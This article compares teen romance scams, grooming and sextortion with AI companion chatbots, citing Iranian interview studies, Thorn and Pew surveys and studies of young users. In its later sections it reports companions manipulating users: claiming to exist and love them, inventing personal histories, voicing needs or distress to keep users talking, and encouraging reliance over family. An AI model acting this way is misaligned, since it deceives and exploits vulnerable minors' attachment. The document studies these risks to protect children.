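# Teen romance scams as a model for how AI companions could exploit minors

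## What are romance scams, sextortion and AI companions?

A romance scam is a criminal fraud in which someone with a false identity pretends to love a person to get money, sexual material or something else of value. An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting personality that a company offers for friendship, romance or emotional support. It is a legal consumer product, and in its present form is only a few years old. In both cases, a teenager can grow attached, through a screen, to someone who does not exist. How much further the similarity goes is an open question, and it matters in practice because many minors (people under 18) now turn to chatbots for company or advice.

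### Romance scams, grooming and sextortion

The U.S. Secret Service's *Stay Safe Online* classes the romance scam as a confidence scheme, in which the scammer wins the victim's trust and then exploits it. Amirkhani, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual course in *My Parents' Expectations Were Overwhelming*. The scammer invents an idealised partner, contacts the victim (mostly by private message) and manipulates the victim's feelings. The scammer makes a request only once the attachment is strong, often inventing an emergency so that the victim acts quickly. The process can take months or even years, according to *Romance scams*, a guide from the British children's charity Barnardo's.

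Most of the research behind that description is about adults, typically middle-aged women in Western countries. Amirkhani and colleagues, by contrast, interviewed 16 people in Iran whom scammers had deceived at ages 14 to 17.

Grooming means building trust and attachment to make later exploitation easier. Child-protection bodies often define it more narrowly. The website Child Safety in Europe, for instance, uses the word only for a relationship that someone starts with a child to bring about sexual contact. Researchers on romance scams also use it when the aim is money. This wider sense is more useful for a comparison with chatbots, because the victim experiences much the same courtship whatever the scammer wants.

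Sextortion means threatening to share someone's sexual images to get money, more images or sexual acts. According to the FBI's *An Online Threat to Kids and Teens*, it most often begins when a young person believes they are talking to someone their own age who is interested in a relationship, though in some cases the first message is a threat. In a newer variant, offenders seek money. The typical offender in NPR Illinois' *FBI warns about growing threat of sextortion* (2024) poses as an attractive girl, befriends a teenage boy on social media or a gaming platform, and then either gets sexual images from him or convinces him that the offender already has them, so the threat can work even if the offender has no images.

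Some child-protection organisations dislike the word "sextortion". ECPAT's *Overview Terminology Guidelines 2025* (2025) recommends "sexual extortion" instead, on the grounds that the colloquial term hides the sexual exploitation of a child and risks trivialising it. The objection is fair, but "sextortion" remains the usual term in police warnings and in the research on romance scams.

Grooming, a romance scam and sextortion can follow one another, as in this invented case. Daniel is 15 and has just moved to a new town. In a gaming group he meets "Mia", who claims to be 16 but is actually an adult man. The man grooms Daniel by exchanging messages with him every evening for a month, about the new school and how little his parents listen, and Daniel falls in love. The romance scam succeeds when "Mia" claims to need money for a crisis at home and Daniel sends his savings. Later "Mia" asks for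 an intimate picture. Once Daniel sends one, the affection stops and the man turns to sextortion, threatening to show the picture to Daniel's classmates unless he pays again. Not all real cases include every stage. A scam can end once the victim has sent money, and sextortion can begin without any courtship.

### How an AI companion works

An AI companion is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Given a conversation, it produces the next line. The same model might draft an essay or correct computer code, and by itself it keeps no record of earlier chats. The deployer (the company or person who offers the chatbot to users) makes the model a companion by putting other material around it.

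When a user sends a message, a companion app usually builds a longer text and feeds it to the model. The text opens with the deployer's standing instructions, such as what tone to use, which subjects are permitted and what to refuse. Next comes a description of the character, including its name, age, history and way of speaking. The app then adds notes saved from earlier chats, the most recent messages and the new one. The model produces a reply that fits all of this. Separate programs called filters may check the user's message or the reply for forbidden content before anything appears on the screen.

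If a companion asks how Thursday's exam went, the app probably saved a note about the exam and put it back into the text the model reads. The user can feel remembered. The deployer works with stored text and settings, most of which it can change for every user at once. It also sets the pricing, commonly free chat up to a limit and a subscription for more.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb's slide presentation on teenagers and AI companions, shows how these products vary. Replika is marketed as a personal friend or partner, and users choose its looks and personality. Nomi lets a user create several companions with their own backstories and put them in a group chat. In Robb's view, its long-term memory creates the illusion of a deepening relationship. Character.AI lets users talk to fictional figures, celebrities and anime characters, and create characters themselves. A character's creator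 may therefore be neither the company nor the teenager talking to it, which complicates any question about who is responsible.

### Companion apps and general chatbots

In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend", and identified 489 different apps that advertised companionship. To count, an app needed a character with a recognisable and continuing identity, free conversation rather than a choice among fixed replies, and answers from a generative model rather than a script. They judged this from the store descriptions, so the count reflects what the apps advertised.

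ChatGPT and Claude are not companions by those criteria, because they have names but no lasting social identity like the kind Replika sells. People still use them for company, and companions are getting harder to distinguish from other chatbots. When Brigham and colleagues made their selection, the Grok app had a "companions" feature on iPhones but not on Android phones, so whether it counted as a companion depended on the phone.

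The distinction matters for the comparison with scams. Whoever deploys a virtual girlfriend intends to offer romance. But when a teenager starts confiding in a homework assistant, the company may not have planned the attachment, although features such as memory and a warm tone can still encourage it.

### How many minors use them, and for what

The best-known figure is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report published by the non-profit Common Sense Media on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The survey also found that 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them every day.

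The 72% figure may overstate how many teenagers use AI companions. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. A teenager who had once chatted idly with ChatGPT could easily have answered yes. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, reports that Robb himself found the number so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them.

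A 2026 survey suggests that some such confusion, or at least a very broad reading of the question, did play a part. In *Talking to machines*, a study for Australia's online safety regulator, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) gave 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 a list of named products, then sorted the products by how their makers marketed them. Only 8% of the children had ever used a dedicated companion, while 78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT. Age explains little of the gap with the American figure, because only 10% of the 13- to 17-year-olds had used a companion.

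American data on particular products support this. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, in which 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. Character.AI is only one companion app, so the share who have used any companion app must be at least 9%. The Australian figure is also uncertain, because the children came from an online panel of volunteers and some may not have reported using companions, particularly as they joined the survey through a parent. A reasonable estimate is that about one teenager in ten has used a dedicated companion app in each country. Several times as many have used some chatbot as a companion.

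Teenagers mostly use companions for unromantic purposes. In Robb and Mann's survey, 33% of all teenagers used them for some kind of social interaction or relationship. The most common of these uses was practising conversation (18% of all teenagers), followed by emotional support and role-play at 12% each. Nine per cent had a companion as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. *How Teens Use and View AI*, based on Pew Research Center's autumn 2025 survey, covers chatbots in general and also reports 12% for emotional support or advice. That figure is more trustworthy than the 72% because two surveys with differently worded questions produced it.

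The Australian study separates AI assistants from AI companions. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal, mainly advice about their health or what to do in a situation. Companion use was more social. Among teenagers, 21% of companion users had flirted with the chatbot or treated it as a partner, compared with 5% of assistant users. The 21% figure is based on fewer than 50 teenagers, so it can only suggest the direction of the difference.

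More recent American surveys include younger children but do not separate companions from other AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

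Most teenagers do not seem strongly attached to AI. Only 11% of the teenage users in the October survey said they enjoyed it "a lot". In Robb and Mann's survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with their friends than with companions, and 6% spent less. Only 5% of children asked in March 2026 said they would go to a chatbot first with feelings or a personal problem.

But the minority who rely on chatbots differ from the rest. Among AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time, 45% had talked to AI about feelings or problems, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Herbert and colleagues found that 17% of Australian children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, as had 27% of teenagers who were not heterosexual or were still working out their sexuality (a group of only 96). A single survey cannot establish whether companions make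 children lonely or lonely children go looking for someone to talk to.

Parents often don't know that their children use AI companions. In Australia, 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an AI assistant.

### The four elements of the comparison

Daniel's story has four elements: a perpetrator (the man behind Mia), a need on the victim's side (a lonely boy's wish for someone who listens), means of pressure (attachment, lies and threats) and something taken (first money, then a sexual image). To test the likeness to AI companions, we can ask which of these elements are present when a companion's user is a minor.

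The need is the easiest to find, at least for some users, as the figures on loneliness suggest. The perpetrator is the hardest to find because a companion chat doesn't require a person on the other side, and a company that charges for conversation is not a fraudster merely because a customer grows fond of the product. But the company does write the instructions and collect the subscription, so its role is open to argument.

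Companion apps sell attachment as part of their product. That attachment could be used to pressure users, but selling it doesn't show that anyone does this. Determining whether companions also produce lies and threats requires examining what they say in conversations. Users might give up money or sexual material, as in a scam, or time or private information, which scam research seldom counts as losses. In Robb and Mann's survey, 24% of teenage companion users had shared personal information with a companion, such as their real name, their location or a secret.

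Amirkhani and colleagues write about human scammers and do not discuss chatbots. Applying their pattern to AI companions is therefore an inference, and it could hold for some elements of the pattern but not others.

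## How do scammers get money and sexual material from teenagers?

Some scammers spend months becoming the person a teenager confides in before they ask for anything, while others obtain one intimate picture and demand money the same day. Only the slow method depends much on the teenager's attachment to the scammer, so the two methods have different implications for AI companions. The fullest account of the slow method with minors is the Iranian interview study by Amirkhani and colleagues.

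### The Iranian interviews

The 16 participants were aged 18 to 26 when interviewed. The paper gives their ages at the time of the scam as 14 to 17, but its participant table lists one, Zahra, as 13. Fourteen were female and two were male. Ten came from rural areas and six from cities. All the names are pseudonyms.

Finding participants was difficult because relationships before marriage are illegal in Iran and ordinary recruitment could have drawn official attention. The lead author, Sima Amirkhani, has 12,000 followers on her Persian-language Instagram account about romance. Eleven participants answered posts there and five came through personal contacts, all unpaid. The interviews took place by voice or text message, often late at night so that relatives wouldn't overhear. They lasted between 40 minutes and two and a half hours, and each began with a request to describe what happened before,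 during and after the incident.

Participants had to report that, before they turned 18, someone using a fake identity had deceived them out of something of value. The researchers turned away several people who were heartbroken after an online relationship but whose partner had not used a fake identity. They counted emotional investment as something of value, and Lili and Zahra lost nothing else. Melisa, Tiam and Amin lost money or gifts, while Sheri, Maria and Shiva lost money and also performed sexual acts under pressure. The scammers wanted only sexual acts or material from the other eight participants.

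Counting emotional investment as a loss makes sense in a study of victims, who often grieve for the relationship more than for the money. Applying that definition to chatbots is risky, because any companion a teenager falls in love with would then have taken something from them, and the comparison between companions and scammers would be true by definition. The 14 participants who lost money or sexual material are a safer basis for the comparison.

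### First contact

The Iranian participants met their scammers on Instagram and Telegram, where they already talked to their friends. None met on a dating app, where Western romance scams typically begin with an attractive false photograph, because such apps are banned or carry a stigma in Iran.

The scammers most often faked a social connection. A woman posing as a man wrote to Melisa and falsely claimed to be a friend of someone in her chat group, which had formed after a party. Hiva met her scammer in a Telegram group for people from her province. Many Iranian chat groups belong to a particular neighbourhood or region, so a stranger in one seemed somewhat familiar. Nina trusted the app itself, partly because her friends used it.

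Sheri and her scammer talked as ordinary members of a group for months before he began writing to her privately. Amin's scammer first replied to pictures on Amin's public Instagram account. Several scammers mentioned marriage early on, which made them sound serious in these communities, though a Western parent would probably find it alarming in a message to a 16-year-old.

Then the conversations grew longer. Nina and her scammer chatted almost every night for about a year, often until four or five in the morning, and she said he filled all her free time.

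Amirkhani and colleagues write that it typically took several months to get from first contact to the grooming itself. But seven of the 16 scams in their participant table lasted three months or less from start to finish, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the durations cover only the romance. Half of the scams were over within five months, and the longest lasted four years, so "slow" here means weeks or months of daily contact, and only sometimes years.

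### Relief from pressure at home

The scammers offered teenagers relief from pressures they already faced, which differed between the countryside and the city. Ziba said that families in her region start pressing girls to marry at 13, and that people consider a girl unlovable if nobody proposes. When a man online told her that he loved her and wanted to marry her, he was offering what her family was waiting for. In the cities, the pressure came more from classmates. Zahra wanted to show that she was lovable too, since everyone else seemed to be in a relationship. Tiam was too shy to ask a girl out and had always hoped that one would approach him, so when a girl in a Telegram group showed interest, he believed his turn had come.

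Strict supervision pushed other teenagers towards the scammers. Lili's parents limited her contact with friends and her time outside the house, so a boy on Telegram was attractive partly because they knew nothing about him. Sarah observed that adults closely controlled the real world but had not yet managed to control the virtual one.

School was the other source of stress, mainly for participants whose families saw education as the way to a secure future. Sheri's parents wanted her to study medicine, which she hated, and she was preparing for the Konkoor, Iran's competitive university entrance exam. She felt depressed, and accepting the man's offer of a relationship eased her stress because he paid attention to her. Nina's scammer promised to help her study for the same exam.

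Some of this help seems to have worked. Lili said that the man's attention made her calmer, and there is no reason to doubt her. Sheri's scammer encouraged her to be brave enough to talk to her parents, which could have been good advice from anyone else. Amirkhani and colleagues describe it as manipulation in the language of care. They are probably right about the motive, but Sheri could not have seen it in the message. At this stage a scammer and a kind friend write much the same things, so a teenager can hardly tell them apart until the scammer asks for something.

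### How attachment, lies and threats worked

Amin was 17 and in love for the first time. Whenever he began to wonder who the girl really was, she threatened to end the relationship if he stayed suspicious, so he stopped asking. The scam lasted two months and cost him money. He was so afraid of losing her that the scammer didn't need a compromising picture or secret to control him.

Real messages between fraudsters and victims contain similar tactics. In *The Language of Romance Crimes*, Carter (2024) analysed 71 extracts from 30 cases of romance fraud. It isn't a study of minors, but unlike the Iranian interviews, it doesn't rely on anyone's memory of what the scammer wrote. In one exchange, a woman asks for her money back, and the fraudster answers that he is depressed and is going to kill himself. In another, a woman refuses to send money, and the man reminds her of her "promise" to be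 there whenever he needs help. Early in the courtship, he himself had introduced the idea that they would always be there for each other.

Carter finds this kind of reversal throughout the cases. Once money is involved, the fraudster treats the promises the couple made in the romantic stage as obligations. The intense affection of the early stage gives way to "trauma bombing", in which the fraudster responds to each doubt or refusal with a display of suffering, so that the victim comforts the fraudster instead of questioning them.

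When a victim noticed something wrong, the scammer lied to keep the scam going. Sheri was 16 when hers began. She discovered through a blog that the man was using a fake photograph. He told her that he was ugly and had used the picture out of insecurity, and she felt sorry for him and stayed. She also believed that his phone camera was broken. The relationship lasted four years, so she was an adult for about half of it. Inexperience explains part of this, as Amirkhani and colleagues suggest, but she would hardly have accepted such a poor excuse if she had not already been attached to him.

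Melisa's case involved attachment and lies but no reported threats. When she was 17, she sent small amounts of money over two months, for online purchases and phone credit, to someone she believed was a man. The person was a woman, who never asked her for anything sexual.

When Mahi was 14, a man who had befriended her asked for a picture without her hijab, then pressed her for naked ones. When she resisted, he threatened to send the pictures he had to her father. He wanted more sexual material, so each time she gave in, he had more to threaten her with. A man trapped Maria, who was 16, for two years. He made her perform sexual acts on video calls, and she kept paying for his phone credit. She said she complied out of fear and shame.

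The threats in Mahi's case depended on pictures she had sent while she still trusted the man. Carter describes the same dependence in the fraud messages and argues that fraudsters plan for it. They collect intimate pictures, private messages and home addresses during the affectionate stage, to use if the romance stops producing money. Carter calls this "romance fraud enabled sextortion". The evidence for it is weaker than for the rest of the analysis, because the sextortion messages come from victims who let websites publish them, usually without the victims' own replies. Still, it explains why a scammer might stay affectionate for months, since the affection both persuades the victim and yields material for later threats.

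### Why nobody told their parents

No participant felt safe telling their parents about the relationship, even while they believed it was genuine and would lead to marriage. Sex outside marriage is a crime in Iran, and a daughter's sexual reputation affects the standing of the whole family. Lina was certain her family would only blame her, and Hiva was afraid of how her father would react. The threat against Mahi worked because of this same fear, since she did not expect her father to take her side.

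Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 by an American child-safety organisation, suggests that this is only partly peculiar to Iran. In the survey, 24% had experienced sextortion before they turned 18. Of those victims, 30% had faced threats to get them into trouble with family, friends, school or the police, so the threat that worked on Mahi is not unusual outside Iran. But 23% of the victims had told their parents, and only about one in seven had told nobody. Shame keeps many teenagers quiet in Iran and elsewhere, but Iranian law and family honour probably explain much of why none of the teenagers in the Iranian accounts told their parents.

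Victims who couldn't turn to their parents got help from siblings and friends. Mahi told her sister, who was ten years older and threatened the man with legal action. Mehri's sister made her more cautious, and friends at university later helped her break off contact. Melisa's scammer avoided video calls, disappeared for 19 days and then came back asking for money again. By then Melisa had realized it was a scam, and a friend urged her to go to the police and told her she had nothing to be ashamed of. Siblings weren't always supportive, though. Zahra's sister was furious with her and said she had expected better.

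In other cases, the scammer ended contact. Tiam's scammer disappeared once she had his money. Maria's scammer told her that he had come to like her, that he had only wanted to teach her not to trust strangers, and that she should break her SIM card, which she did at once. Amirkhani and colleagues take this to mean that he had developed real feelings for her. But the only evidence is his own word, and he had coerced her for two years. He could just as well have told her to break the SIM card to make himself harder to trace.

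The harm continued after the scams ended. Sona slept badly and did worse at school. Lili's mother found out and stopped trusting her, and Tiam said his whole family now thought he was stupid. Hiva, who was 15, attempted suicide repeatedly over a year. She believed she could never marry and was afraid of what her father and brothers might do to her. Her fear of them seems to have affected her at least as much as what the scammer had done.

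### What the interviews can support

Participants were recalling scams that had happened one to ten years earlier. Amirkhani and colleagues did not interview minors, for ethical reasons, and they accept that people reshape such stories over time. Someone who now knows that the affection was false may remember each kind message as a tactic. The researchers also could not check participants' ages or experiences, although participants were unpaid and had little reason to invent them.

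Most participants followed an Instagram account about love and break-ups, and all were willing to talk about what had happened. Teenagers who never realised the person was fake and those who saw through the scammer in the first week could not have volunteered. The second group might have told us what protects teenagers.

The paper also has no comparison group, a problem that matters more for chatbots. It traces the scammers' success to an attachment that the victims lacked at home, but plenty of Iranian teenagers have strict parents and exam stress and never fall for a scammer. Without interviewing some of them, the researchers could not establish that a lack of warmth at home made the difference. The victims' accounts support a more modest conclusion, that they experienced the scammer as relief from particular pressures and give this as their reason for staying.

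Marriage at 16, the Konkoor and the fear of fathers and brothers belong to a specific culture, and Amirkhani and colleagues do not claim that their findings hold everywhere. They suggest that in more liberal societies, competition among peers or worries about body image might have the same role as honour and marriage in Iran. This is a guess, but their urban participants make it plausible.

### Sextortion built on a single image

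The fast method needs almost none of this. In FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a joint investigation with the Associated Press, a teenage boy in Canada sends a nude picture to someone he thinks is a girl. The scammer immediately threatens to post it to his family, friends and boss. He pays $500 and asks whether they are done, and the scammer replies, "Not just yet." The reporters found the person behind the account, a Nigerian student in his early twenties called Ayomide. He had learned the method from friends, and said he felt bad but had to make money.

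In financial sextortion, the victim need not feel much beyond attraction and curiosity before the threat arrives. After that, the scammer relies on panic. Roberta O'Malley of the University of South Florida studied online communities of victims and surveyed 169 men and boys who had experienced this crime. Garcia reports in *New USF study reveals the hidden toll of financial sextortion* that offenders mainly target men aged 18 to 30, though boys aged 14 to 17 are often affected too. Victims described shock, shame and a lasting worry about who might still have the pictures. In a separate study by O'Malley, nearly 54% of victims had thought about suicide to some degree. These findings come largely from adults, and Garcia does not give separate figures for the boys.

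Thorn, which has the best data on speed, found that threats often follow quickly once an online offender has a picture. Among victims who had knowingly shared a picture with someone they knew only online, 29% received the first threat within a day, compared with 7% when they knew the person offline. Only 16% of the online group were first threatened more than a month after sharing the picture. The groups are small (56 and 65 people), so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide. Thorn measured the time from when the victim shared the picture, so its figures don't show how long the courtship lasted before that. A man who courted a girl for six months and threatened her the day after she sent a photograph would appear among the fast cases.

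The survey also corrects the idea that sextortion is always the work of distant strangers. In Thorn's sample 36% of victims knew the offender in person, and about half of these named a current or former partner. The demands varied accordingly:

| What the offender demanded | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| More sexual images of the victim | 39% |
| A meeting in person | 31% |
| Staying in or returning to a relationship | 25% |
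| Money | 22% |
| Sexual activity online, for instance by webcam | 19% |
| That the victim hurt themselves | 9% |

Victims could name more than one demand. Boys and young men were more than twice as likely as girls and young women to face a demand for money, while girls and LGBTQ+ youth were the most likely to face demands for more images. The Iranian cases are few but consistent with this pattern. Both male participants lost only money, as did one of the 14 female participants, Melisa.

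About four in ten victims neither gave in nor came to harm in any of the ways Thorn listed. But 18% sent more images, 15% stayed in or went back to the relationship, and 15% hurt themselves. Offenders known only online rarely carried out their threats, as far as the victims knew (8%, against 33% of those known offline). This hardly matters to the offender if the victim believes the threat for long enough to pay.

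Reports of financial sextortion are rising quickly. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, or NCMEC (2026), the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. By August 2026 it had received over 40,000 for the year, all concerning minors, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). In Britain, reports by under-18s to a service called Report Remove have already passed the 2025 total, and 95% of them involve boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026).

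Part of the American rise may come from changes in reporting. Most reports come from technology companies, and NCMEC points out that a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, requires companies to report the online enticement of children, as they already had to report abuse images. A shift to encrypted messaging lowers the number of reports, because companies can't read the messages. Surveys avoid both problems. In research cited by FRONTLINE, the share of American middle and high school students who say they have experienced sextortion tripled in a decade, to nearly 15%. Thorn found a rate of 20% among those aged 13 to 17. A fair estimate is therefore that between one in seven and one in five American teenagers have experienced sextortion of any kind, not just by strangers who want money.

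Teenagers lose little money by adult standards. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion to the bureau's internet crime centre in 2025. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and reported losing about $1.3 million, or roughly $115 each, compared with around $2,400 each for complainants over 60. Reported losses from romance and confidence fraud, a separate category that combines all ages, were about $40,000 per complaint. These figures help explain why the Iranian scammers so often wanted sexual material. A patient fraudster can hope for an adult's savings, but a 15-year-old usually has only pocket money and phone credit. Financial losses are also a poor measure of the harm to teenagers. More than 60 minors around the world have killed themselves after financial sextortion since the end of 2021, according to a security analyst quoted by FRONTLINE.

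### Which pattern is closer to AI companions?

The slow scam is the closer model for AI companions. A companion app offers much of what the Iranian scammers offered during the grooming, including replies at four in the morning, interest in exam stress and no sign of disappointment. The incentives are also partly alike. A romance scammer builds a long relationship because an attached victim brings in money later, and a subscription company also earns more from users who stay. An offender like Ayomide wants the picture and the payment as soon as possible and has no reason to prolong the relationship.

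Fast sextortion also requires a person who has the picture and might send it to someone. Nobody is in that position when a teenager chats with an ordinary commercial companion. The fast model becomes relevant when a criminal runs the chatbot.

Even the slow pattern only partly fits AI companions. The first stage fits worst, since the scammers had to invent a mutual friend or a shared home town to get a reply, whereas a teenager who wants a companion downloads the app and starts the conversation. Mahi's case also fits poorly, because the threat depended on a man who could reach her father. Lili's and Amin's cases fit better. Lili felt calmer because someone paid attention to her, and a chatbot can supply attention of a sort. Amin gave up his doubts because he was afraid that the girl would leave. A chatbot could produce the same warning, or a softer plea not to go, without having any pictures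 of the user.

In Thorn's survey, offenders demanded that victims stay in or return to a relationship more often than they demanded money. This demand came disproportionately from offenders who were themselves minors or whom the victim knew offline, so it has more to do with jealous ex-partners than with organised fraud. But the deployer of an AI companion has most reason to want continued contact, and a search limited to demands for money and images would miss it.

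The rising sextortion figures are of little use for judging AI companions. NCMEC's 50,000 reports concern threats over sexual images, and in most of them a stranger demanded money. No agency counts the teenagers who, like Lili, spent months attached to someone who did not exist but lost no money or pictures.

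## Do AI companions use attachment, lies and threats as the scammers did?

Most of the detailed evidence on how AI companions treat people who love them comes from young adults. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. They were aged 18 to 25, except one who had just turned 26. Most used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, but six had their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

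Thirteen of the 16 also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read some of what the chatbots had written, whereas Amirkhani and colleagues had only the victims' memories of what the Iranian scammers wrote. But the participants chose the excerpts. A few participants had already posted about their relationships online, and ten were still with their companions. A sample like this can show that companions sometimes behave in a certain way, but not how often they do or whether they would do the same with a 15-year-old.

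### Attachment

In the Iranian cases, the scammer usually proposed the relationship, and some chatbots did too. A 23-year-old woman who used Claude and Gemini received an essay that ended with thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, the chatbot asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed to a romance. On Character.AI, a character told a 21-year-old woman that she was the most important person in its life and more or less proposed marriage.

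Both women were free to say no, and a proposal is hardly pressure. A companion resembles a scammer more closely when it presents needs of its own. A 24-year-old man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. A 20-year-old woman using an app called Maoxiang told her companion each morning that she loved it. However often she swore that this was true, it kept asking whether she really did, or was only there because it met some need of hers.

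This resembles the "trauma bombing" that Carter found in fraudsters' messages to adults, but those fraudsters wanted money. In these two chats, the user gave only reassurance and more conversation.

Some companions also presented themselves as more understanding than the user's family. When a 23-year-old woman's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people didn't understand. This goes a little further than anything the Iranian participants reported, though a sympathetic friend might say much the same. The participants' complaints about strict parents were their own, and Sheri's scammer even encouraged her to talk to her parents.

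Other replies encouraged contact with people but also reliance on the companion. One woman told her Replika that she would like to go out and talk to people instead. It agreed that this might be good for her, but said that until then she would always have it. She was 21 when she took part in the study, but was probably close to 18, the youngest age in the study, at the time of these chats, since they were several years old and she had been worrying about starting college. When the companion told her "you have me", she began to see it as a person rather than a tool.

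The nearest equivalent for minors is a collection of Reddit posts. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used keywords to filter 895,600 posts from 260 forums. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of exams or parents. The final set contains 3,930 posts by 3,523 people.

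Nobody verified the writers' ages. The keywords also favoured posts about attachment, distress and attempts to stop, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common such experiences are. The researchers reworded the quotes to protect the writers.

Even so, the accounts resemble what the young adults described. When one user told a character that they would be away for a while, it responded as if it were upset and wanted them to stay. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because this seemed to hurt the chatbot. Some users gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, and another kept using the chatbot instead of studying for upcoming exams.

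These users' reasons also resemble those in the Iranian cases. They could reach the chatbot when parents were unavailable or friends didn't know what to say, and nobody in the conversation could judge them. A teenager quoted in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), another study of online posts, told the AI things they kept from the people around them, and asked why a robot understood them better than their friends and family did. Lili described much the same relief when a man on Telegram paid attention to her.

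The chatbots sometimes helped users, as Lili's scammer did, but some of their help led users towards other people. One user in the Reddit collection practised romantic conversations with a character and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in the chat before using them with people. No scammer in the Iranian accounts helped a victim towards a romance with someone else, which a scammer would have had good reason to avoid.

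Of the three means of pressure, attachment has the best evidence among minors. The Reddit accounts show that some young users feel obliged to a companion, and that some companions produce messages likely to cause that feeling. In April, Drexel University (2026), where Namvarpour and colleagues work, reported that some teenagers worried their attachments to companions were becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline.

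### Lies

A romance scam needs a false identity. Melisa believed that the woman writing to her was a man, and Sheri fell in love with someone else's photograph. Companies usually sell companions openly as AI, so this deception is missing. That is the largest difference between the two cases so far.

Telling users that a companion is an AI doesn't remove every lie. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) distinguishes three claims that a machine's design or words can make about it: that it is like a human, that it has intentions (agency) and that it is someone (selfhood). Each claim includes the ones before it. A company can truthfully state on the download page that its product is an AI while the character in the chat claims to be someone who misses the user.

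*Disclosure By Design* (2026) counts a reply as an explicit human claim if the chatbot says it is human or denies being an AI, and puts evasive answers in a separate category. None of the replies that Chen and Hiniker quote is an explicit human claim by that definition, although many participants reported that their companions claimed to be "real".

The quoted claims are about existence and love. DeepSeek told an 18-year-old woman that it truly existed, whether she believed it or not. The woman whose parents opposed the concert asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that it probably did love her. Her question shows that she knew it was not in the real world, but she still came to believe in its love, which is the belief a romance scammer most needs a victim to hold.

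Companions also invent personal histories. The woman who used Maoxiang was travelling alone and sent her companion a photograph of where she was. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she later found, and said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. When a 20-year-old trans man told his companion about relatives who did not understand his autism, it said its own family had seemed to hate that it was autistic.

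The second story is close to the Iranian scammers' claims of a shared home province or a mutual friend. In both cases an invented common experience made a stranger feel familiar. But a user who sets up a role-play has asked for a fictional character with a past. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, has one test for invented personal details and another for failing to say clearly that the chatbot is an AI when the user expresses love or dependence. The second fault matters more here, because an invented childhood does little harm to someone who is enjoying a story but much more to someone who has started to rely on the chatbot.

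Users can be moved by what a chatbot says even when they know it isn't real. A 22-year-old man sent ChatGPT photographs of his terrible staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said they both knew it was virtual, but he felt that it existed and was deeply touched. The traveller also knew that the business trip was made up, but was no longer lonely for the moment.

The same is true of some minors. The user who felt guilty about a classmate knew that the chatbot was not real. Another user in that collection sometimes could not tell whether they remembered something from ordinary life or from a chat. After an update changed a familiar character, one user wrote that for them the character was dead. In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, one teenager concluded that AI companionship was an artificial connection, like talking to a mirror. Another thought that ChatGPT had got angry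 and asked whether such systems were becoming conscious. A label saying "AI" may mean less to a child who is unsure what an AI can feel.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how younger adolescents respond to a chatbot that plays down being an AI and to one that stresses it. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and was always there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings and kept to an informational tone. Excluding 27 who did not want to chat with either, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the other, and 19% liked both equally. The children also felt closer to the warm chatbot and trusted it more, although they did not find it significantly more helpful.

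The warm chatbot appealed more to children with difficulties at home. On a scale where 50 is average, parents' ratings of family relationships averaged about 47 for children who chose it and 52 for those who chose the chatbot that stressed it was an AI. The children who chose the warm chatbot were also more anxious. Amirkhani and colleagues had no comparison group for their claim that scammers supplied an attachment missing at home. Kim and colleagues did, and their result is consistent with that claim, but the gap is modest, and the children chose between conversations they had read without chatting with either bot.

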